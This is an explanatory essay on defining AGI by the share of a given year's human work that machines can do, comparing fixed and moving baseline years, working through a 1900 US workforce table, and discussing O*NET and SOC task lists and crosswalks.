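# Defining AGI by Human Work in a Given Year: How Well the Definitions Hold Up Over Time

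## What it means to measure AGI against human work

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can match or exceed people across a very wide range of tasks, unlike a program that only plays chess. There is no agreed definition. METR's *AGI*, an overview from an organisation that tests AI systems, gives the common meaning as ability at or above the human level on the vast majority of cognitive tasks. It also lists definitions by economic effect, such as $100 billion in profits or 10% growth in world output. Other definitions count a machine as AGI when it can do most of what people do for a living. These are human-benchmarked definitions, because what human workers can do sets the threshold.

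Paid work is a convenient measure because governments already count it and employers already put a price on it. But it changes. Farming employed 41% of the American workforce in 1900 and 2% in 2000 (Autor, 2015, *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?*), so "most of the work people do" covers different work in different years. The baseline year is the year whose jobs and tasks the machine has to match. Only a minority of definitions specify one.

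### Tasks, jobs and occupations

A hypothetical receptionist at a dental practice spends 16 hours of her 40-hour week answering the phone and booking appointments, 10 on payments and insurance forms, 8 greeting patients and calming the nervous ones, and 6 opening up, tidying the waiting room and sorting the post. Answering the phone is a task, a unit of work within a job. Her job is all the tasks she does at that practice. Her occupation is "receptionist", a category that also includes people at hotels and law firms whose work is rather different. An economy's task mix is all the tasks its workers do, in the proportions in which they do them.

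The standard list of tasks for the United States is O\*NET, a Department of Labor database. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) counts 18,797 task statements in it, most of them with a score for how important the task is to its occupation. *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability* (2026) calculates a task's weight by dividing its importance score by the total for the occupation. Weights can also be based on hours, numbers of workers or wages. The receptionist's phone work takes 16 of 40 hours, so its weight by hours is 0.4.

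Estimates depend heavily on whether one counts tasks or whole occupations. In the best-known case, recounted in *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026), Frey and Osborne scored 702 American occupations as wholes and put 47% at high risk of automation. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn accounted for the variety of tasks within each occupation and got 9–14% across OECD countries. Counting tasks can also give the higher figure. If every worker had the receptionist's week, and machines could do only the phone work and the paperwork, they could do 65% of all tasks by hours but no complete job.

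### Four definitions and their purposes

Nils Nilsson, a Stanford computer scientist and one of the early leaders of AI research, argued in *Artificial Intelligence, Employment, and Income* (1984) that AI would drastically reduce the need for human toil and that people ought to welcome it. His 2005 *AI Magazine* article, "Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!", made employment the measure of AI itself. Nilsson proposed replacing the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, with an "employment test". To pass, AI programs "must be able to perform the jobs ordinarily performed by humans". He would measure progress as "the fraction of these jobs that can be acceptably performed by machines". He expected colleagues to complain that this was far too hard, and replied that human-level AI must mean doing all of these jobs, since humans do them. The Foresight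 Institute's *robo habilis* reprints the article's central passage.

Nilsson also had a research programme to promote. His article's abstract says that human-level AI would imply that "most of the tasks that humans perform for pay could be automated". *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) quotes the abstract and takes this up as a pragmatic goal for the field. Nilsson wanted researchers to reach it with general systems that could learn a job from a teacher, rather than with a special-purpose program for each job. The abstract sets a different bar from his employment test, because it refers to "most of the tasks" while the test refers to "the jobs" people do. Brynjolfsson (2022) quotes the same sentence from the abstract in an essay that warns of a "Turing Trap", in which power becomes concentrated and those without it have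 no way to improve their position. He objects to human-like AI as an aim, which does not undermine the employment test as a measure.

In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked four groups of experts when machines would reach roughly human ability. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) explains that they avoided "human-level intelligence" because the term tends to provoke resistance, and "singularity" and "artificial general intelligence" because those terms would have associated the survey with particular groups. They instead coined "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) for a machine that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". One expert replied that they could not say what a typical human is. Müller and Bostrom themselves came to doubt the word "most", which could mean most of the professions on a list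 or the professions that most working people do. A machine that could replace every shop assistant, driver and cleaner would cover a large part of the workforce but only three professions.

In 2016, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, planned to make the risks of advanced AI a major priority. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016), which Holden Karnofsky wrote for the organisation, describes the kind of AI it had in mind. He called it "transformative AI", meaning roughly AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because this left much to judgement, he added a more detailed definition with three alternative conditions. One concerns AI that could do all the work of the scientists behind such a revolution, and another concerns technology, such as surveillance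 or autonomous weapons, that drives one directly. The remaining condition concerns human work. It covers AI that can perform "tasks that currently (in 2016) account for the majority of full-time jobs worldwide", tasks that earn over half of the world's wages, or both. The AI must do them unaided, at a cost in the same range as employing people.

Karnofsky distinguished transformative AI from both AGI and HLMI, and considered it mostly the less restrictive term. His clause therefore doesn't strictly define AGI, though its wording would work equally well in an AGI definition. He didn't separately explain why he specified a year. The most likely reason comes from his remark that AI of this kind would probably be enough for a major economic transformation relative to the economy of the day, since a transformation needs a starting point. He also meant the detailed version to help people judge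 later whether transformative AI had arrived, and "currently" would have been little help without a year.

The OpenAI Charter, which METR dates to April 2018, sets out the principles by which the company intends to pursue its mission. Its mission sentence defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", but the Charter contains no list of such work and no method of measuring it. One of OpenAI's commitments depends on this definition. If a value-aligned and safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. The typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years, and judging that chance requires knowing which work counts. OpenAI has since published another statement of principles, in which AGI figures less prominently, as heise online's *OpenAI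 redefines its mission* (2026) reports.

### The automatable share

One quantity makes it easier to see what the presence or absence of a year does. The automatable share, A(t, b), is the share of the work of baseline year b, by the weights of year b, that the machines of year t can do. In symbols:

A(t, b) = Σᵢ wᵢ(b) · cᵢ(t)

The sum runs over every task i that people did for pay in year b. Each task has weight wᵢ(b), and the weights add up to 1. cᵢ(t) is 1 if the machines of year t can do the task and 0 otherwise. If the receptionist's week represented all the paid work of 2016, and the machines of 2026 could do only her phone work and paperwork, then A(2026, 2016) = 0.4 + 0.25 = 0.65.

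Scoring each task as one or zero is a simplification. *The Delegation Divide* (2026) rates tasks at four levels, from step-by-step help for a human who still produces the output, up to an agent that completes the whole task to a standard a competent worker would accept, given only the goal and access. Karnofsky's "unaided" corresponds to that top level, and cᵢ(t) is best reserved for it. A share of 0.65 also does not mean that machines alone could produce 65% of the output. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes an economists' model in which every required task must be done before there is any product, so a front desk does not deliver 65% of its service if nobody lets the patients in.

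In this notation, Karnofsky's clause becomes A(t, 2016) > 0.5, weighted by either jobs or wages. Its baseline is fixed, so someone who applies it in 2040 still looks at the work of 2016. The other three definitions don't specify b, so the reader has to supply it. The Charter's wording permits two readings. Read as a document of its time, it becomes A(t, 2018) > 0.5, which also has a fixed baseline. But if "economically valuable work" means whatever is valuable on the day of the comparison, the Charter's definition becomes A(t, t) > 0.5, which has a moving baseline.

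The two readings can give opposite results for the same machine. Suppose that by 2026 online booking has cut the receptionist's phone work from 16 hours to 4, and the practice has her spend the other 12 with patients. The machines of 2026 can still do the phone work and the paperwork, but these now take up only 14 of her 40 hours. A(2026, 2026) is therefore 0.35, compared with 0.65 for the work of 2016, so the machines meet the threshold of one half for the work of 2016 but not for the work of 2026.

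Nilsson saw part of this problem. *What is AGI?*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI safety, quotes a later passage of his article in which he asks only whether machines can automate jobs, not whether anyone has automated them. He chose this test partly because many of the jobs of his day would probably disappear, as the manufacture of buggy whips did. That suggests a list of jobs from around 2005 that stays valid after the jobs are gone, but he never stated the year. In his history of AI, Nilsson (2010) restated the goal as machines that can do "what we now pay humans to do", where "now" could mean the year of the book or the present.

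### Feasibility and adoption

Nilsson's amendment separates feasibility, which is whether machines could do the work, from adoption, which is whether anyone uses them for it. Discussions of AI and jobs often conflate the two. A(t, b) measures feasibility. AI Impacts (2014), a research project on the future of AI, states the rule as "Think feasibility, not adoption", and sets aside ways in which being human is itself an advantage, such as being acceptable as a juror.

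Frey and Osborne's work shows how hard it is to tell afterwards whether the technology could not do a job or employers did not adopt it. A panel of machine-learning experts judged some 70 occupations for them and classed accountants, loan officers and judicial law clerks as fully automatable in 2013, given sufficient data. Bessen and colleagues (2020) point out that nobody had fully automated these jobs in 2013, or by the time they were writing. Employers may not have adopted technology that already existed, or the experts may have been wrong about what it could do. Bessen and colleagues doubt that the panel's assessments were accurate, but employment figures alone are not enough to establish which explanation is right.

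A requirement on cost falls between requiring feasibility and requiring adoption. In the economists' framework, a firm gives each task to the worker or the machine, whichever is cheaper, so a machine that costs ten times the wage goes unused. AI Impacts distinguishes AI that can reproduce a human at any cost from AI that can replace one at a human's price. Karnofsky's definition required something close to a human's price. The other three definitions have no condition on cost, so a prohibitively expensive demonstration might satisfy them.

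Law and custom raise a similar difficulty. *The Delegation Divide* records four barriers to handing over a task: it needs a physical presence, someone has to be legally accountable for it, it depends on personal trust, or it requires systems and places that an agent would not normally reach. Lacking a body plainly limits what a machine can do, but a law requiring a licensed professional's signature does not limit it in the same way, because a human has to sign even if the machine does all of the work. Whoever writes the definition has to say whether such a task counts.

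Adoption also affects the measure when the baseline moves. Once machines have taken over a task completely, people are no longer paid to do it, and it drops out of the work of year t. New work may take its place. Hernández-Orallo, writing for the OECD, observes that where AI has had an important impact, people do different tasks, many of them new, such as monitoring the AI systems. If adoption were quick enough, A(t, t) could stay low while machines did more and more of what people used to do.

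### What a usable definition has to settle

Anyone who wants to apply a human-benchmarked definition has six choices to make, and none of the four definitions covers them all:

- the baseline year, and whether it stays fixed or moves with the date of the comparison;
- the task list, including whether physical work belongs on it, which METR for one leaves out of its own working definition;
- the weights, since a count of professions and a count of workers can give different answers to what "most" means;
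- the comparator, that is, the human worker whom the machine has to match, with which tools and at what cost;
- the test by which a machine shows that it can do a task, for which MIRI suggests a special vocational exam for each job on an agreed list;
- the judge who looks at the results and declares that a machine has met the threshold, a role that Karnofsky left to each reader.

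## Fixing the baseline year or letting it move

The history of farming provides one argument against a fixed baseline and another against a moving one. Farming employed 41% of the American workforce in 1900, 21.5% in 1930, 4% in 1970 and 1.9% in 2000, according to the USDA Economic Research Service's *The 20th Century Transformation of U.S. Agriculture and Farm Policy* (2005). An acre of corn took 38 hours of labour in 1900 and about 2 hours in 1997. Better seed and fertiliser helped, but much of the saving came from machinery, above all the tractor, which replaced some 22 million work animals. By 2002, farming made up 0.7% of GDP.

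### The case for each baseline

In 2025, two users of the online forum LessWrong drew opposite conclusions from this kind of history. *ParrotRobot's Shortform* (ParrotRobot, 2025) starts from the definition of AGI in OpenAI's Charter, which requires AI to outperform humans at most economically valuable work. More than half of the people in England once worked in agriculture, so if that era is the baseline, farm machines already do this. ParrotRobot thought that made no sense, because farm machines obviously don't produce half of today's economic value. ParrotRobot found it more natural to let the economy adjust first, so that AI qualifies if it can still do more than half of the valuable work after people have moved into other jobs. More than half of GDP would then go to AI, and far less than half to workers.

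Another user, robo, disagreed. Suppose someone in 1800 wants to know how much mechanised farm equipment will matter to humanity, and telephones 2025 to ask what share of the economy is devoted to it. The caller learns that the share is tiny, as it is for top hats, and concludes that neither will be important. An American caller would have been badly misled, since 72% of the country's workforce was still in agriculture in 1820, according to *Historical Statistics of the United States* (2006). The caller should have asked how much of the work of 1800 the machines of 2025 can do.

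Robo worried about a future in which AI can do any remote job at almost no cost, but manual work is still valuable. People would then earn their living from manual work, and AI would do little of the work that anyone was still paid for. ParrotRobot replied that people in that world wouldn't say they had AGI, since AI still couldn't do most of what they did all day. ParrotRobot also objected to robo's alternative, because fifty years of gradually improving software could automate half of today's tasks, and that would feel like ordinary economic growth rather than the arrival of AGI.

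Both objections are sound, but they disagree over what the definition is for. ParrotRobot wants the term to fit what people at the time would recognise as AGI, and robo wants to know how much a technology changes. A company that has promised to act when AGI is close, or a forecaster whose prediction will be scored, needs a threshold that doesn't move. That is a strong reason to prefer a fixed baseline, provided ordinary automation can't satisfy it.

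ParrotRobot's income test also has a weakness, because income depends on price, and the price of a service tends to fall when machines can supply it cheaply. If AI did nearly all office work for almost nothing, its share of GDP might be small for the same reason that farming's is.

### How ordinary automation can satisfy a fixed baseline

Tom Davidson, who studied the pace of AI progress for Open Philanthropy, raised the same problem from the technical side in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023). He suggests that people may already have automated over 80% of the cognitive tasks of 1700, when most people worked in agriculture, using methods that come nowhere near automating the rest. He offers the figure as an illustration, without a calculation. He argues that there are often simple ways to automate a large fraction of the work but no simple way to automate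 the remainder. AI might likewise take over a fifth of the cognitive tasks of 2020 without being close to taking over all of them. If that took many decades, he writes, it might feel like "progress as normal".

A fixed baseline becomes easier to satisfy as time passes, even if no one builds a machine with general abilities, because inventors have more time to automate that year's work one task at a time.

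### Why a moving baseline recedes

In *On the "economic definition" of AGI*, computer scientist Julian Togelius (2024) reads OpenAI's definition as having a moving baseline and concludes that it is hopeless. He argues that once machines outperform people at some kind of work, that work becomes less valuable and people mostly stop doing it. They find other work, much of which nobody could have imagined beforehand, just as nobody a thousand years ago would have predicted management consultants or rheumatologists. He finds it preposterous to claim that any technology will be better than people at the work they take up specifically in response to it.

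Farming shows two ways that work can drop out of a moving baseline. Its share of workers fell from 41% to 1.9%, so it counts for less, and its tasks changed. A farm worker in 1900 walked behind a plough, and one in 2000 drove a tractor. The tractor does the 1900 worker's task, but the human task is now driving, and an ordinary tractor can't drive itself. A moving baseline therefore gives the tractor hardly any credit, even within the remaining 1.9%.

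A simple model puts both failures into the same economy. Suppose that each year machines learn to do a fraction r of the work that was beyond them the year before. Employers take L years to hand that work over, and the displaced workers then move to work that machines can't yet do. On a fixed baseline, the automatable share after n years is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

With r at 2%, it passes one half in year 35. On a moving baseline, the only automatable work left in the count is the work that machines can do but employers haven't yet handed over. Call its share F. Each year rF₀ of all work joins this backlog, where F₀ = 1 − F is the share still beyond machines, and it stays there for L years. The backlog settles where

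F = rL(1 − F), so F = rL / (1 + rL)

If r is 2% and L is ten years, F is one sixth. It stays at one sixth for as long as automation continues at that pace, even after machines have taken over almost everything people did at the start. If r is 20% and L is still ten years, F is two thirds.

A moving baseline therefore measures how far adoption lags behind ability. In this model, F passes one half only if rL is greater than 1, which requires machines to learn much faster than employers can reorganise. If employers adopted every machine immediately, F would be zero until no human work remained, and undefined after that.

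The model depends on an assumption that Togelius also makes, that displaced workers always find something machines can't do. This has been true so far, but past machines couldn't learn a new occupation. If AI can learn new work as fast as people invent it, the assumption fails and F rises towards 1. Togelius considers this possibility preposterous, but it is what the definition is supposed to detect. His complaint that an economic definition is relative to a particular time and culture is stronger. Naming a year doesn't remove that relativity, but it makes clear what the comparison is relative to.

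### A test on the workforce of 1900

Today's machines satisfy an old baseline more easily if they may have human operators. The table below compares the two cases for the United States in 1900, using occupational groups from the Census Bureau's historical table and weighting each by its number of workers. In the last two columns, 1 means that the machines of 2026 can do nearly all of the group's work, ½ means about half, and 0 means little or none. These scores are rough judgements based on the result of the work rather than the method, so a lorry counts as doing the work of a horse and wagon.

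| Occupational group, 1900 | Workers (thousands) | Share of workforce | With a human operator | Unaided |
|---|---:|---:|:---:|:---:|
| Farmers and farm managers | 5,763 | 19.9% | 1 | 0 |
| Farm labourers and foremen | 5,125 | 17.7% | 1 | 0 |
| Operatives, including miners | 3,720 | 12.8% | 1 | 0 |
| Other labourers | 3,620 | 12.5% | 1 | 0 |
| Craftsmen and foremen | 3,062 | 10.5% | ½ | 0 |
| Managers, officials and proprietors | 1,697 | 5.8% | ½ | ½ |
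| Private household workers | 1,579 | 5.4% | ½ | 0 |
| Sales workers | 1,307 | 4.5% | ½ | ½ |
| Professional and technical workers | 1,234 | 4.3% | ½ | ½ |
| Other service workers | 1,047 | 3.6% | 0 | 0 |
| Clerical workers | 877 | 3.0% | 1 | 1 |
| **Automatable share** | **29,030** | **100%** | **81%** | **10%** |

The machines pass easily if they are allowed an operator. Tractors, combine harvesters and milking machines cover most farm work. Mining equipment and sewing machines cover much of what the 660,000 mine workers and 413,000 dressmakers among the operatives did, and lorries replace the wagons of 374,000 teamsters. The groups scored ½ are more debatable. Factories can make most of a house's components, but people still fit them together on site, as many of the 596,000 carpenters did. A washing machine does a servant's laundry but not the childcare. These doubts don't change the outcome,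 because the share is still 66% if every ½ in that column is lowered to 0.

Requiring unaided work reverses the result. Only clerical workers score 1, because AI agents can now do their letters, copying and bookkeeping. Managers score ½ because more than half of them ran shops, and AI can order stock and keep accounts but can't staff the counter. Professional workers score ½ partly because they included 436,000 schoolteachers. AI can explain a lesson and mark the work, but it can't keep order in a classroom of seven-year-olds.

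Farming matters most here because it has the greatest weight and its machines are close to the threshold. *Meet the First U.S. Farmer to Plant His Entire Crop Autonomously* (Morgan, 2026) reports that in 2026 a Kentucky farmer, Quint Pottinger, became the first in the United States to plant his whole crop with a driverless tractor. He fitted a conversion kit to a small tractor, which planted 2,000 acres. Driverless machines still need people, however. In *The rise of the autonomous farm*, Kreutzer (2026) explains that with the machines made by his own company, John Deere, somebody starts the job, monitors it remotely and corrects it when necessary. TechTarget's *AI and robotics yield bumper crops down on the farm* reports that the company plans a fully autonomous production cycle for corn and soybeans by 2030.

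Even that would leave out much of the farm work of 1900, because a typical farm then produced about five commodities and people tended its animals. Experts also disagree about how soon whole farms could be fully automated. FarmingUK's *Driverless tractors promise farm savings but hurdles remain, report finds* reports that one contributor to an industry report expects mostly autonomous machinery to reach dealers within five to ten years, while another thinks fully autonomous farms may be several decades away.

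Someone who counted remote supervision as unaided might give both farm groups and the operatives ½. That would raise the share from 10% to 35%, still well short of half.

The figures for 1900 are reconstructions. The Census Bureau's *Occupational Trends in the United States 1900 to 1950* fitted them to the occupational classes of 1950, drawing on earlier estimates. Some of the occupation figures from before 1910 are at best roughly comparable with later ones, according to the bureau's *Comparative Occupation Statistics 1870-1930*, which reassigned to farming about 670,000 people whom the 1900 census had recorded simply as labourers. Confusing farm labourers with other labourers doesn't affect the totals above, because both have the same scores. Farm occupations make up 37.5% of this table, compared with 41% in the Department of Agriculture's report, but using that figure instead wouldn't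 change either verdict.

There is no comparable table for 1700. If the American farming share of 72% in 1820 is any guide to an older farming economy, farm machines with operators would pass the halfway mark without any other technology. Without operators, machines would do as badly as they do against the 1900 baseline, or worse, because there was less office work to offset the farm work they couldn't do.

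So an earlier baseline isn't necessarily easier. In the same census table, clerical, professional, managerial and sales workers grew from 18% of the workforce in 1900 to 47% in 1970. The same unaided scores give 33% for 1970, against 10% for 1900. The content of office jobs changed in those seventy years, so the comparison is loose, but AI that works at a desk clearly does better against a later year. Togelius makes the same point by imagining a language model sent into the distant past with a computer and a large battery. It would be of little economic use because it couldn't sow the fields or milk the cows.

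### Three ways to exclude ordinary automation

The word "unaided" in Karnofsky's 2016 clause already excludes most of the machinery that produced the 81%, but it may not be enough in the long run. Engineers could make tractors, looms and lorries fully autonomous one by one, each with its own special-purpose system, and eventually satisfy the definition without building anything general. There are several ways to guard against this.

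One option is to set the threshold close to 100%. Davidson reserves the term AGI for AI that can readily perform all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. In the simple model above, with r at 2%, raising the threshold from 50% to 95% only delays the date from year 35 to year 149. A high threshold excludes ordinary automation only if the last tasks are harder than the others, and Davidson gives a reason to expect this. Computers have tended to succeed where they can exploit large amounts of data, speed, reliability or memory, and tasks that don't reward those strengths may be far harder to automate.

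The drawback is that a few hard-to-automate tasks can delay the verdict. If the threshold is 100% and the list is O\*NET's, a machine that does 18,796 of the 18,797 tasks fails. A threshold of about 95% avoids this while still requiring much more than a majority, but it also delays the verdict until long after most of the economic change may have begun, which makes it a poor trigger for precautions.

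A time limit would address ParrotRobot's case of fifty years of gradual software. The definition could require machines to go from doing a small share of the baseline year's work to doing most of it within, say, ten years. Davidson tracks a similar period in his forecasts, from 20% of cognitive tasks to 100%. This speed is a useful measure of disruption, since workers and governments can adapt over thirty years to changes that would overwhelm them in three. But if the definition included a time limit, a machine that followed eight years of rapid progress would be AGI, while an identical machine that followed thirty years of slow progress would not, and no test could tell them apart. It is better to report the speed separately.

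The remaining option is to require one general system to do the work. This gets closest to what separates AGI from the machinery of the past two centuries. The 81% for 1900 comes from thousands of unrelated inventions, such as the combine harvester, that can't be taught other jobs. For the same reason, Nilsson wanted general systems that could learn a job. Davidson instead allows AGI to be many AI systems working together, which is reasonable if the question is what AI as a whole can do to the economy.

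It is hard to define what counts as one system. A commercial AI product may pass each request to one of several models, and those models may call on other software, so counting components won't settle the question. A more practical rule is that the system should be able to take on tasks drawn at random from the baseline year's list, including ones it wasn't built for, without engineers developing a new machine for each. Together with a fixed year and a requirement that the system work unaided, that rule excludes the tractor and the loom, and it doesn't depend on how quickly the technology arrived.

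### Definitions by economic effect

Another approach looks at AI's effect on the world instead of comparing tasks. Karnofsky's broader definition of transformative AI, to which he added the clause about the work of 2016, depends only on whether the change is at least as large as the agricultural and industrial revolutions, so it needs no task list. It also works well for the caller from 1800, who could learn that mechanisation had changed how nearly everyone lived, even though farming later became a small part of GDP.

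Open Philanthropy later published a clarification because most people who encountered the definition underestimated how large a change it meant. Talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" had accustomed them to something much smaller. The clarification plots six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history. The change that followed the industrial revolution was much larger than those associated with the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution and the two world wars.

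Even so, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, object that it is unclear what would count as comparable to the industrial revolution. They propose three levels of transformation, each illustrated from history. Nuclear weapons changed warfare and international relations irreversibly but had few uses elsewhere. Electricity spread through the whole economy. The agricultural and industrial revolutions changed the nature of civilisation. They argue that in all these cases no motivated group could undo the change afterwards, whatever its resources. The levels make disagreements clearer, though someone still has to judge which level a given technology has reached.

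Timing is a more serious problem. Open Philanthropy's clarification notes that the eventual impact of the industrial revolution may have been essentially guaranteed by 1810, although most of it had yet to happen. Anyone who waited for the effects would have missed the point at which the outcome was settled. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone add that widely used technologies often raise productivity noticeably only after many complementary inventions. Davidson also expects a delay. If AI is aligned (does what its developers intend), he guesses that it might go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them in about three years, but that deployment might take around ten years to go from 20% to over 95% of economic tasks. Workers whose jobs are at risk will resist, and people will be wary of handing over important decisions.

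An effect definition therefore measures adoption as well as ability, and it can be applied only after the effects have appeared. It also covers different machines than a definition based on the jobs a machine can do. Karnofsky meant his term to include AI that transforms the world through a few abilities, for example by generating scientific hypotheses and designing the experiments to test them. Such AI might speed up science enormously yet be unable to do most jobs. Conversely, a system that could do every job would have no effect if its owner kept it switched off. Karnofsky acknowledged that neither of his two definitions strictly implies the other, though he thought that AI meeting the detailed one would quite likely meet the broader one. Effects matter to a grant-maker deciding which dangers to prepare for, but they are a poor way to establish whether a particular machine is AGI.

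### When machines can do everything

Some economists avoid choosing a year by defining AGI as the end point of automation. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) defines AGI as technology that makes it feasible to do all economically valuable work with computing power. A stricter version requires machines to do every useful task more productively than people. If "all" includes every job that anyone has done or will invent, the automatable share is 1 whether the baseline is 1900, 2016 or the present day, so fixed and moving baselines agree.

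People might still have jobs in such a world, so continued human employment would not show that AGI had failed to arrive. Suppose a machine can write 100 reports or give 10 haircuts in an hour, and a person can write one report or give one haircut. The machine is faster at both, but it gives up ten reports for each haircut, while the person gives up only one. As long as machine time is limited, it makes sense to leave some haircuts to people. Restrepo reaches a related result for the long run, in which the economy automates all the work that would otherwise hold back growth but may leave some less essential work exclusively to humans, whose wages settle at the cost of the computing power that could replace them.

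This makes the limit useful in economic theory for working out what happens to wages and growth once machines can do everything, but much less useful for deciding when to act. Nobody can test a machine on jobs that don't exist yet, and machines would pass any threshold of one half long before they could do all the jobs that do exist. OpenAI's promise to assist a rival project is meant to take effect before that project succeeds, so the company needs a threshold that somebody can recognise in advance and an already complete list of work.

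## Listing the baseline year's work and following it through later changes

A fixed baseline needs a written list of the work people did that year. For the United States, the occupations usually come from the Standard Occupational Classification (SOC), which federal agencies have to use when they publish statistics on occupations. The tasks within each occupation come from O\*NET. Both change every few years, so a definition that relies on them has to name the version it uses.

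### Where the occupations and tasks come from

The current SOC dates from 2018 and divides all work done for pay or profit into 867 detailed occupations, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Revising the Standard Occupational Classification*. The first two digits of each occupation's six-digit code give the broad field, so animal scientists (19-1011) are in group 19 with other scientists. Someone whose job spans two occupations is classified in the one that requires more skill. Work that fits no other code goes into an "All Other" code. An occupation gets its own code only if the Bureau of Labor Statistics or the Census Bureau can collect data on it, which is hard while the occupation is small and scattered. The government first issued the SOC in 1977 and revised it in 1980, 2000, 2010 and 2018. The next version is due to take effect in 2028, so a new occupation can wait a decade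 for a code.

O\*NET gets its task data mainly from questionnaires. The Department of Labor surveys workers at a random sample of businesses about their occupations, covering about 200 occupations a year. For small or new occupations, O\*NET's *Supporting Statement B* allows experts to answer instead if they have worked in the occupation for at least a year and have five years' experience as a worker, trainer or supervisor.

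The O\*NET survey covers occupations in turn, so no release of the database describes a single year. The O\*NET archive records updates to 116 occupations in August 2016 and to about 100 in each of the years before and after. At that pace, updating all of the roughly 900 occupations takes about nine years. Someone who applies Karnofsky's clause about the work of 2016 with that year's database is therefore using some descriptions from well before 2016, which matters little for roofers but more for programmers.

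Employment figures have the same problem to a lesser degree. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) gives estimates for May 2025 that combine six survey rounds going back to November 2022. The survey also leaves out the self-employed, private household workers and most of agriculture. A judge who wants to count farmers, or nannies whom families employ directly, has to add them from household surveys.

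For a definition that covers the whole world, as Karnofsky's does, the natural choice is the International Standard Classification of Occupations (ISCO), which the International Labour Organization maintains. The current version, ISCO-08, has 436 detailed groups, each with a short description of typical tasks. Countries usually collect data under their own classifications and convert the results. ISCO has no task ratings like O\*NET's, so researchers often use the American ones. These work tolerably for accountants but badly for farmers, since an American crop farmer spends much of the year with machinery and a smallholder in Malawi may do the same jobs with a hoe.

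Whichever source a definition uses, its author should store a copy. The O\*NET archive goes back to April 2003, which covers all four definitions discussed earlier, but its contents change between releases. O\*NET's *Appendix 4. Content Updates Since Release 4.0* records that the "Tools Used" file, which listed the equipment for each occupation, stopped with release 30.2. The database may change further, because the Department of Labor has asked the public how to modernise it, as the Administration for Children and Families' *Modernizing Federal Workforce Information Tools* reports. A stored copy should include the task file, the employment table for the same year and the manual that explains the codes.

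### Tasks that disappear, change or appear

The list of the baseline year's tasks stays fixed while work changes. Some listed tasks disappear, some keep their names while their content changes, and new work appears that isn't on the list. A definition needs a rule for each case, and every rule has drawbacks.

When people stop doing a task, it should stay on the list with its original weight so that the baseline remains fixed. But the task becomes harder to test every year, as the equipment is scrapped and the people who could do the work retire. Eventually nobody is left to show what competent performance looked like. Whoever writes the definition can limit this problem by collecting sample work and marking standards in the baseline year, while that's still easy.

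A judge also has to check that a missing task has really disappeared from the job. O\*NET used to keep a task if at least 10% of the people surveyed said it was relevant to their job. In release 29.0, from August 2024, it raised the minimum to 25%. The change affected 80 occupations with new survey results and another 466 task statements across 228 other occupations. Anyone who compared the task lists from before and after would find tasks missing because of the new minimum, and might wrongly conclude that machines had taken them over.

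When a task changes but keeps its name, the change is easier to miss because nothing in the list shows it. Fernández-Macías, Gómez and colleagues (2018) point out in *A multidisciplinary task-based perspective for evaluating the impact of AI autonomy* that the tasks within an occupation can vary a lot over time, especially in how people do them, while the occupation's label is more stable. They classify tasks by content (what the worker is trying to achieve) and by methods and tools, which depend more on the period and the society.

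Given that distinction, a workable rule is to keep the content of the baseline year's tasks fixed and let the method vary. If the task in 2005 was to tell callers when the dentist could see them, a machine passes by telling them correctly, whether or not it uses a telephone switchboard. The rule has two drawbacks. First, someone has to decide what the task was for, and people may disagree. A caller in 2005, for example, might have wanted some reassurance along with the appointment. Second, a machine can pass on the 2005 version of a task and be of little use for the work that the same description covers in 2026. This follows from fixing the baseline, and the remedy is to report a current figure next to the baseline one.

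Work that first appears after the baseline year should stay off the list, because adding it would change the baseline. But as the economy changes, leaving out new work makes meeting the definition less informative about what a machine can do in the current economy. For example, a machine that could do all the paid work of 1940 might be unable to help a web designer.

It can also be hard to tell whether work is new. In release 29.3, O\*NET added "emerging" tasks involving drones to 55 occupations. Suppose one of these tasks is for a building inspector to fly a drone over a roof. The inspector still wants to know whether the roof is sound, so by the rule about content this is the old task done with a new tool, even though the database lists it separately. Training an AI system to recognise cracked tiles is a better candidate for new work, because nobody needed that done before.

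### What crosswalks lose

When a classification changes, its publisher usually issues a crosswalk, a table that matches the old codes with the new ones. The crosswalk loses nothing if one old code becomes one new code, but it can lose information when codes split or merge.

Suppose an occupation had 100,000 workers in the baseline year and the next revision splits it in two. Today the two parts have 150,000 and 50,000 workers, and machines can do the work of the larger part only. A judge who applies today's proportions to the baseline year would count 75,000 workers as doing automatable work. But the larger part may have grown quickly from only 40,000 workers in the baseline year. The crosswalk shows which old and new codes correspond, but not how many workers belong under each new code. Unless someone has coded the same workers under both systems, the true figure could be anything from nearly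 none of the 100,000 to nearly all.

Merging occupations also loses information. When O\*NET moved to the 2018 SOC in release 25.1, 53 occupations received ratings aggregated from one or more predecessors and labeled as transitional. Some ratings, including those for education and training, weren't available until new surveys supplied them. If a task was central to one of the merged occupations and trivial in the other, the combined rating is inaccurate for both.

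The people who maintain the SOC adopted a principle in 2018 that the data should stay comparable over time as far as possible, and they want new occupations in the 2028 version to be easy to match with the 2018 ones. Even so, matching a definition from 2005 to the 2028 version will mean following it through three revisions, and the errors accumulate.

The best protection is to calculate A(t, b) without a crosswalk. The calculation uses the tasks and weights of year b, so the old codes are enough. A judge needs a crosswalk only to bring in present-day material, such as people to compare the machine with or a benchmark that uses current codes. Where a code has split, giving the range of possible results is more honest than giving a single number.

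### How quickly the work changes

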